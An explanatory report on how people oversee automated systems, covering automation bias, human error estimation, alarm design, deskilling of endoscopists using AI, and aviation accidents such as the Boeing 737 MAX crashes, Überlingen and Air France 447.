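People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

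The West Point study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of cases, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is misleading as a measure of aversion to AI, because it appears to include cases in which the person had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 45 per cent is a share of 1,592 cases, which is close to the total number of times the public should have received AI advice on the easier images. Each participant had five of these images, and four of the nine versions of the test involved AI advice, which gives about 1,560 cases.

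Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the adviser is well-intentioned and reached the estimate independently, so by that standard people usually give advice too little weight. The pathologists moved about halfway, which would have been reasonable if the program had been equally good on every image. But they also moved towards its bad estimates, although less far.

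Overruling a machine's yes-or-no decisions increases the number of correct ones only if more than half of the overruled decisions were wrong. Suppose a machine makes 100 such decisions and gets 95 right. A supervisor who reverses ten of them at random will, on average, reverse 9.5 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones, which reduces the number of correct decisions to 86. A supervisor who reverses only four, three of which were wrong, raises it to 97. Choosing mostly wrong decisions to reverse gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

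Experts can catch a machine's errors when they have information the machine lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to a drug is right to reject a program's standard dose, even if the program is usually better at choosing doses. A doctor who rejects it because of a vague feeling that the dose is high may well do harm. People can also resist bad advice when they can check it themselves, as the cadets show. The model predicted that they would refuse to switch to the AI's wrong answer about 92 per cent of the time. An owner therefore learns very little from counting overrides unless somebody later finds out how many were right.

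### Putting a number on human error

Engineers doing a safety calculation can sometimes measure the probability that a person will miss a machine's error, but more often they estimate it by human reliability analysis. One well-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), came out of the American nuclear industry. An analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and looks up a basic error probability for each step. The analyst then raises the probability for conditions such as stress or a confusing display, and allows for the chance that somebody notices and corrects the mistake.

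In an invented example, a person checking a valve under normal conditions fails to notice that it is open 1 time in 500. An analyst multiplies this by five because the check takes place during an emergency, giving a failure rate of 1 per cent. If a second, equally careful person checks the same valve independently, both will miss the error 1 time in 10,000.

THERP has a rule for checks that are not independent. The analyst judges how much the second check depends on the first, for example because the same crew does both, or because both people read the same display within minutes of each other. The method then gives a new failure probability for the second checker, on the assumption that the first has already failed. If N is the second checker's failure probability when working independently, the results are:

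| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's chance of failing, if N is 1% | Both fail, per 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

When there is high dependence between two checks, a second checker who would normally fail 1 per cent of the time fails 50.5 per cent of the time once the first check has failed. Replacing this person with someone who normally fails a tenth as often only lowers the figure to 50.05 per cent. Making the second check less dependent on the first would help far more.

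The fractions in these formulas are round numbers based on expert judgement. They are useful because they stop analysts from claiming very low error rates just by adding checkers. But the choice between moderate and high dependence changes the answer more than threefold, and two competent analysts might choose differently.

An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggests that even the row for high dependence can be too optimistic. They compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks with an automated aid. The crews were just as likely to miss an event that the aid failed to announce, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from it. The second person added no measurable protection, as if dependence had been complete. Both crew members used the same aid, so when it failed to announce an event, neither had a prompt to look.

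A person who checks a machine can depend on it. In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid had a miss rate about 14 times that of students without one, so an analyst who used the unaided rate for both groups would have greatly underestimated how often the aided group missed things.

### Does a better machine make a worse system?

If people stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, making it more reliable might seem to do more harm than good. Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a manufacturer reduces a machine's faults from one in 100 uses to one in 1,000, and its supervisors become so complacent that they miss 60 per cent of its errors instead of 20 per cent:

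| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faults per use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of faults that supervisors miss | 20% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors per use | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 1,667 |
| Uncaught errors in 100,000 uses | 200 | 60 |

The supervisors now miss three times as large a share of errors, but the number of uncaught errors still falls by a factor of 3.3. The effect of complacency is also limited, because supervisors can't miss more than 100 per cent of errors. If they start by missing 20 per cent, their miss rate can rise at most fivefold. Cutting faults by a factor of more than five therefore leaves fewer uncaught errors per use, even if the supervisors stop watching altogether. The same limit applies to the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about, provided that an error counts as missed when someone notices it but can no longer deal with it.

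Small improvements in reliability are riskier than large ones. If the manufacturer only halves the fault rate, from one in 100 uses to one in 200, and users still go from missing 20 per cent of faults to missing 60 per cent, uncaught errors rise from one in 500 uses to one in 333. Confident advertising of a modest upgrade could have this effect.

The experiments give only partial support for the idea that people are more likely to miss a system's errors when it is more reliable. In the 1992 study, people were not significantly worse at monitoring the more reliable of the two systems with constant reliability. Kahn and colleagues write that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the research they cite compared consistently accurate automation with automation whose accuracy varied. That comparison does not separate the effect of higher reliability from the effect of steadier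 reliability.

The 1992 figures suggest, however, that people using a less reliable machine could let fewer malfunctions go unnoticed. The changing system missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions every ten minutes, but its users caught more than 80 per cent of these, so fewer than 0.9 went unnoticed. The better steady system missed only two, but its users would have had to catch more than 55 per cent of them to do as well. If they caught as small a share as the steady group as a whole seems to have caught, more malfunctions went unnoticed with the better steady system than with the changing one. People probably stayed alert because the machine kept changing, so this result doesn't justify making machines less reliable.

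Total harm can grow even if each use becomes safer, because the machine may be used more. With the new machine in the first example, uncaught errors return to their old level of 200 if use grows by a factor of 3.3, and reach 600 if it grows tenfold, to a million uses. Owners have a reason to use a machine more when it becomes more reliable, and may start giving it jobs they would never have given the old one.

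Heavier use also leaves reviewers less time for each output. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each of 20 outputs, but only 72 seconds on each of 400. The reviewer will then probably miss a larger share of errors, even without being complacent. The factor of 3.3 assumes that the miss rate stays at 60 per cent as use grows, so an owner who doesn't hire more reviewers may reach the old level of harm sooner.

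Removing another barrier has a similar effect. Suppose an interlock stops nine out of ten uncaught errors. In 100,000 uses, the old machine then causes 20 harmful events and the new one causes six. If the owners remove the interlock because they think the new machine is too good to need it, the new machine causes 60. They may feel safe doing this because a person is still watching. That person may later take the blame when the whole system has failed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", The Straits Times recounts, because the person absorbs the responsibility as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

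The remaining errors may also do more damage than the ones the manufacturer removed. In this example, the new machine does more total harm if each uncaught error is more than 3.3 times as damaging as before. That could happen if the manufacturer fixes common, minor faults first and leaves rare ones that arise in unusual conditions nobody has practised for.

Owners also have to subtract the errors that people made in the same work before the machine took it over. For example, if people did 900,000 jobs by hand and left one uncaught error in every 1,000, those jobs produced 900 errors. With the new machine, they produce 540. If nobody did the work before, all 540 errors are new.

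## Matching people's reliance to the machine's reliability

Warning people that a machine can be wrong does little good by itself. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid made mistakes but still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Reliance depends more on how designers divide the work between people and the machine, set the alarms and present the results, and on how owners keep their staff in practice. Any of these can bring people's reliance closer to what the machine's reliability warrants, or push it further away.

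### Dividing the work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers decide what to automate and how far. The model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At each stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. A NASA presentation gives the example of a collision-avoidance aid for pilots, which can show all nearby aircraft or only the biggest threat. It can then offer a choice, such as climbing or turning left, or tell the pilot to climb. Researchers call the combination of stage and level the degree of automation (DOA).

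Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their team's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. While the machine worked, a higher degree of automation generally improved performance and reduced the operator's workload. But operators were less aware of what was going on, and they did worse when the machine failed. The team calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

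On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after a failure. Six of the experiments compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also helped to choose the action. In the only two of these that measured performance after a failure, the correlation was −0.90, which suggests that people should keep making the decisions themselves if they may have to take over. The correlations measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much.

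Researchers disagree about whether the effect holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested people after a failure, and the degree of automation made no measurable difference. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), the same researchers tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

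Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the simulated plant did not close, but the computer guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less aware of what was happening. These are good objections, but they do not supply the missing evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

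The levels of automation may be too crude to settle a particular design. Jamieson and Skraaning recount a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. A designer can instead estimate how a particular machine affects both mistakes in normal use and recovery from failures. Suppose that, when the programs work properly, people make 20 mistakes in 10,000 uses of a program that only diagnoses problems and ten in 10,000 uses of one that also chooses the response. Each program also fails ten times. People recover from eight of these failures if they normally choose the response themselves, but from only four if the program normally chooses it.

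The diagnostic program then leads to 22 mistakes and the more automated one to 16. But the more automated one is worse if an unrecovered failure does more than 2.5 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. Leaving the choice to people only makes sense if they have time to make it.

### Setting the alarm

In the earlier example of an alarm for a rare condition, only about one alarm in 100 was real. The designer can make false alarms rarer by raising the threshold, but the alarm will then miss more real events. The table shows the trade-off for a million checks, 100 of which involve a real event. It assumes the detector's readings follow bell curves of the same width in quiet and dangerous conditions.

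| Threshold | Real events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 99.9 | 59,000 | 1 in 590 |
| Original | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| High | 82 | 100 | 45% |

Raising the threshold avoids about 600 false alarms for each additional event missed, while lowering it adds about 55,000 for each additional event caught. If missing an event could kill thousands of people, even 55,000 false alarms might seem acceptable.

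That calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm. If they do so at the high threshold but respond to fewer than about 83 per cent of alarms at the original one, they will catch more real events at the high threshold. The designer therefore has to know how people respond to the alarm as well as how the detector performs.

False alarms can also lead people to do harm. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which such software raised by 8.1 percentage points the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors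 using AI also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. These removals can add procedures, laboratory costs and anxiety without preventing any cancer.

Adding a second source of information can work better than changing the threshold. Suppose a second, equally accurate detector checks every alarm, with both detectors at the original threshold. If their errors are independent, the two will catch 98 of the 100 events and produce about 100 false alarms. The high threshold produces as many false alarms but catches only 82 events. But if the same dirty lens or electrical noise affects both detectors, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

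Designers can also set two thresholds on one detector. Readings above the high threshold would trigger a red alarm, which would be real nearly half the time and deserve an immediate response. Readings between the original and high thresholds would trigger an amber alarm, and about one in 600 of these would be real. Someone could investigate amber alarms later if the danger develops slowly, but they would include about 17 of the 100 real events.

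### Showing confidence and reasons

A program that gives a confidence score with each answer can help people decide which answers to check. Suppose a program gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200 and recognise every mistake they see. If they choose answers at random, they will find about 20 mistakes. If 80 of the mistakes are among the 200 answers with the lowest scores, they will find all 80 by checking those.

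This works only if the program generally reports higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If it reported 90 per cent confidence in all of these answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but reviewers would not know which to check. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which displayed uncertainty affected how much people relied on a system. They add that reliable confidence figures are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive software.

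Displaying the system's confidence may also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. In this example, 20 wrong answers come with high confidence, and reviewers who check only the low-confidence answers will never see them. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of the high-confidence answers too, even though they will find fewer mistakes per hour that way.

Explanations have a similar weakness, since they can expose a mistake but can also make a wrong answer more convincing if they sound plausible. Language models often write confidently, with citations and a clear structure, and they present invented facts as fluently as real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may mistake this polish for reliability. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Looking up the cases would have exposed the mistake, but the citations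 could make the brief seem well researched to anyone who didn't.

An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer quick to check. A program that reports a tumour, for example, can mark the place on the scan so that a doctor can look there. A paragraph of medical reasoning takes longer to check and may not reflect how the program reached its answer.

Some designs give reasons only for the program's top answer when its confidence is high, and for the alternatives as well when it is low. This could help people see when a decision is close. But if the program has high confidence in a wrong answer, people will see only the reasons for that answer.

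### Making people decide first

People can check a machine more independently if they reach their own judgement before seeing its answer. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes a theoretical case for this in safety engineering, where teams have begun to use AI to list a new product's hazards. An engineer who starts from the AI's list tends to check what is on it rather than search for what is missing, and the list also influences which kinds of hazard the engineer thinks of. For a robot that cares for elderly people, the AI might list collisions and mechanical failures but overlook how a person with dementia would react to a warning signal.

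Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying the AI's work. One proposed alternative is for the engineer and the AI to list hazards separately before someone combines their lists. Another is for the engineer to write a list first and then ask the AI what is missing. Engineers may still doubt a hazard that they found and the AI didn't. Managers may also cut the engineer's time once they see the AI produce a list in minutes.

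Suppose a product has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and an AI program 60. If they work separately and their misses are independent, they will find 88 between them. If the engineer instead starts from the program's list, they will match that total only if the engineer finds 28 of the other 40 hazards. If the engineer finds fewer than ten, the pair will find fewer hazards than the engineer would have found alone. In practice, both will probably find the same obvious hazards, so working separately will probably yield fewer than 88.

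Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment is good evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at their work, but it doesn't show that deciding first would have prevented the decline.

People who decide before seeing advice can still be misled by it. Everyone in the West Point study identified the aircraft before receiving advice, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answer. They followed wrong advice much less often than the students in Skitka's experiment, who did not have to commit to an answer first. This gap is what we would expect if deciding first helps, but the tasks and the people were too different for it to measure the benefit.

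Deciding first also takes some of the time the machine was supposed to save. People may resent this, especially on easy cases, and enter a careless guess just to see the machine's answer. Owners can limit the annoyance by requiring a first judgement only where a mistake would be serious. They should also record those judgements, because if first answers become less accurate while final answers stay as accurate as before, people are probably leaving more of the thinking to the machine.

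### Keeping people's skill

Budzyń and colleagues studied how well endoscopists performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

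This observational study had no comparison group that never received AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, trends over time and other changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), an outside expert also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

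The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was stronger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to fall back towards its normal rate anyway, so part of this pattern may be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, though they were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline.

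Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
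|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant increase was among inexperienced endoscopists while they were using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after AI were nearly the same. But some of them did very few examinations in the last period, and one did only 14.

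Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after people stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the software, since it did not improve their results. Even a temporary decline would matter if a hospital's software stopped working without warning.

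After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it. If the decline was real, regular unaided practice, which is the usual remedy, was not enough to prevent it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less when they used AI, so the endoscopists may have been searching less carefully rather than losing the ability to recognise adenomas. If so, showing them their own unaided detection rates might help more than extra practice.

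A machine can be worth using even if it weakens its users' skills. Suppose AI adds 8.1 percentage points to the detection rate in the examinations that use it, and unaided detection falls by 6 points. A hospital will then find adenomas in more patients overall than it would without AI, provided it uses AI in at least 43 per cent of examinations. But if the software fails in every hospital at once, doctors in all of them will have to rely on their weakened skills.

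People might also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at only six endoscopists, so the evidence is weak, but it gives some reason not to assume that beginners and experts will respond to AI in the same way.

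An organisation can keep reviewers alert and measure how well they check by secretly adding known errors to the machine's output. It counts how many the reviewers catch and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch all of 300 planted errors, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that they miss less than about 1 per cent of errors of that kind. A reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day, with a planted error in one of every 100, would need 600 working days to see 300. Ten reviewers together would need only 60, but their combined result may hide one with a high miss rate.

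The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, including failures to report something. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to spot only the planted ones. Planting also makes errors more common. If the machine errs once in 10,000 outputs, nearly all the errors reviewers see will be planted, so their catch rate may hold only while the planting continues.

### Judging a claimed human check

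Anyone who counts a person as a barrier in a safety calculation should be able to answer the questions below. If they can't, a cautious assessor will set the miss probability at 1, as if nobody were checking.

- **Information:** What can the checker see apart from the machine's own output? A reviewer who gets only the machine's summary has little chance of noticing what it left out.
- **Time:** How long does the checker have for each output on the busiest day? This has to include the time needed to stop the action after spotting the mistake.
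- **Skill:** Could the checker do the task without the machine, and when did they last do so?
- **Authority to refuse:** Can the checker stop the machine without asking anyone, and what happens if the stop turns out to be unnecessary? If managers punish every delay, people will learn to approve.
- **Measured catch rate:** What share of the machine's errors does the checker catch in normal work? The owner needs separate figures for wrong advice and for problems the machine fails to report.

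## How aviation manages reliance on automation

Airlines leave most of the flying to automation, and aircraft manufacturers rely on pilots to step in when certain equipment fails. Fatal accidents are still very rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. It counted only one in 2023, so a single year's rate is a poor guide to the trend. This safety record depends on checks that begin years before an aircraft enters service and continue for as long as it flies.

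### From design to operation

The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could fail and classifies each failure by how severe its effects would be. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the severity class then determines the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. For the most severe classes, engineers also trace the effects of each part's failure and work back from possible accidents to the combinations of failures that could cause them.

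Severity also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. DO-178C, the industry guideline that regulators accept for this purpose, has five levels:

| Level | Worst result of a software failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
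| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

Each objective is something the developers must show they have done, such as tracing the code back to written requirements. None requires them to measure the software's failure rate.

The manufacturer then decides which failures the crew will handle. FAA guidance lets it assume that pilots will respond appropriately if, among other conditions, it has designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The probability calculations leave out human error, so the manufacturer in effect sets the miss probability for these failures to zero. The FAA reviews the assessment but delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

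Pilots qualify on each type of aircraft, largely in a simulator, and return for regular tests. If a new model closely resembles an old one, they may need only a short course on the differences, which saves airlines a lot of money. Pilots memorise the first steps for a few emergencies and use printed or electronic checklists for the rest.

Pilots also learn crew resource management, which covers how to share work, speak up and make decisions together. It grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979. The year before, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Other crew members knew the fuel was low but did not press the point. The training is meant to make a second pilot's check more independent of the first pilot's judgement. Accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure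 how many the training prevents.

Pilots and controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't take away their licence. The reports help identify hazards before they kill anyone, but they can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, because people choose what to report.

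After an accident, the country where it occurred normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft takes part. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's rules as well as the pilots, but it can't order the FAA to change those rules. Companies must increasingly look for hazards themselves. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to have a formal system for doing this to more of the companies the FAA certifies and to commercial air tour operators.

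### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS used a sensor reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

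The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two full movements without correction could bring the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

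Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It repeated the simulator assessment after extending MCAS and kept the classification. A failure classed as major did not require more detailed analyses or a second sensor.

Boeing reported 25 activations of the stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, during or shortly after take-off on 737s. These occurred over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, and most came from faulty angle-of-attack readings. The rate was roughly one per 10 million hours, which is about a hundredth of the maximum allowed for a failure classed as major but about 100 times the maximum for one classed as catastrophic. Whether one sensor was reliable enough therefore depended on what the pilots would do when it failed.

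Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. To assess the hazard, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or with warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

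NTSB investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment and simulator tests both left out the alerts that would accompany a real MCAS failure. In a real failure, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off these alerts, which distracted the pilots from it. Boeing was relying on pilots to counter the failure, but had tested their responses without the conditions most likely to impair them.

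The problem first appeared on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. Mechanics had just fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain knew about the repair and had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Even so, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, before they used two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. They adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

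After landing, the captain logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Indonesian investigators later listed the incomplete log among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have led the mechanics to the fault. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert, but a software mistake meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen.

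A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started at lift-off, and the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not perform them and took about four minutes to find the checklist, which did not deal with MCAS. Meanwhile, air traffic control kept giving the crew new headings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time, then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing everyone.

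Neither pilot had learned about MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the manual and the differences course because it worked automatically and pilots were not expected to encounter it, and the FAA had agreed. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered the flight manual changed to describe the symptoms of a false sensor reading and to instruct crews to leave the switches in the cutout position.

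That did not prevent the second accident. On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off, its left sensor suddenly read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew seem to have used the cutout switches after the second MCAS activation. By then the stabiliser was badly out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric corrections, which suggests the switches were on again. MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

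If false activations of MCAS occurred once in 10 million hours, Boeing's assumption would have required pilots to recover from at least 99 in 100 of them to keep fatal accidents down to one in a billion hours. MCAS misfired on three flights, and two of them crashed. If crews failed only once in 100 times, the chance of at least two crashes in three such flights would be about 3 in 10,000. The two Lion Air flights shared an aircraft, so they were not fully independent, but the assumption still looks far too optimistic.

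Investigators disagree about how much attention the pilots' performance deserves. France's accident investigation bureau accepts the Ethiopian investigators' findings on MCAS but asks for more analysis of what the crew did before it activated (BEA, 2023). The NTSB also published comments, and Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls these separate publications highly unusual. The French criticism is reasonable, since a crew that had slowed down or kept the flaps out might have had an easier time. But the process failed most clearly in the hazard assessment, which was supposed to protect ordinary crews, including ones that made mistakes.

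The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the regulator to:

- make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots on the MAX, taking every possible alert into account, and redesign the system, procedures or training where necessary
- require the same of manufacturers of other large aircraft, and tell foreign regulators about the problem
- develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write them into the rules
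- set standards for displays that help pilots find the most urgent action, and then require such displays.

The third item was overdue, since a joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Five years after the recommendations, the FAA issued a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), that standardised how manufacturers assess aircraft systems, including flight controls, but standardisation does not by itself supply that method.

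Airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months while Boeing and regulators worked on it. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* reproduces Boeing's description of the new MCAS, which acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the column. These changes make Boeing less reliant on any one sensor and on the crew.

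### Why pilots must obey the collision-avoidance system

The MAX accidents seem to support letting pilots overrule automation, but a collision over southern Germany led to the opposite rule. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

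On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. The only controller at work in the Zurich centre was covering two positions while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his warning equipment and telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb, while the 757's TCAS told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people, most of them children.

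The Tupolev crew had some reason to rely on TCAS less than they should have. Their operating manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. German investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The Japanese investigators had not yet published their report when the Überlingen collision happened.

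In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for its member states, made it explicit that pilots must follow instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller has told them to do something else. The only exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft.

This rule would make sense even if controllers were as accurate as TCAS. The two crews can avoid each other only if they follow the same plan, and TCAS gives both crews coordinated instructions at the same time. A controller may be talking to one crew without knowing the TCAS instructions. If that crew weighs the two instructions and chooses the controller's, it may fly straight into the path of the crew that followed TCAS.

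Relying on TCAS is also safer because its task is narrow. It measures the danger directly, and a climb or descent of a few hundred feet is usually harmless even if the warning was false. MCAS had none of these advantages, since it acted on a single unchecked reading and its mistaken commands were dangerous. Engineers later improved the TCAS software to reverse its instructions more reliably when one aircraft went the wrong way, but a crew that disobeys still removes most of the protection.

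### Air France 447 and manual flying skill

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

The aircraft would probably have been safe if the pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until the wings could no longer support it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the pilot flying kept pulling back on the stick for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

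Neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, but lack of practice does not fully explain the accident. The French investigators found that the series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure, and the NTSB compares this with the confusion on the MAX. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

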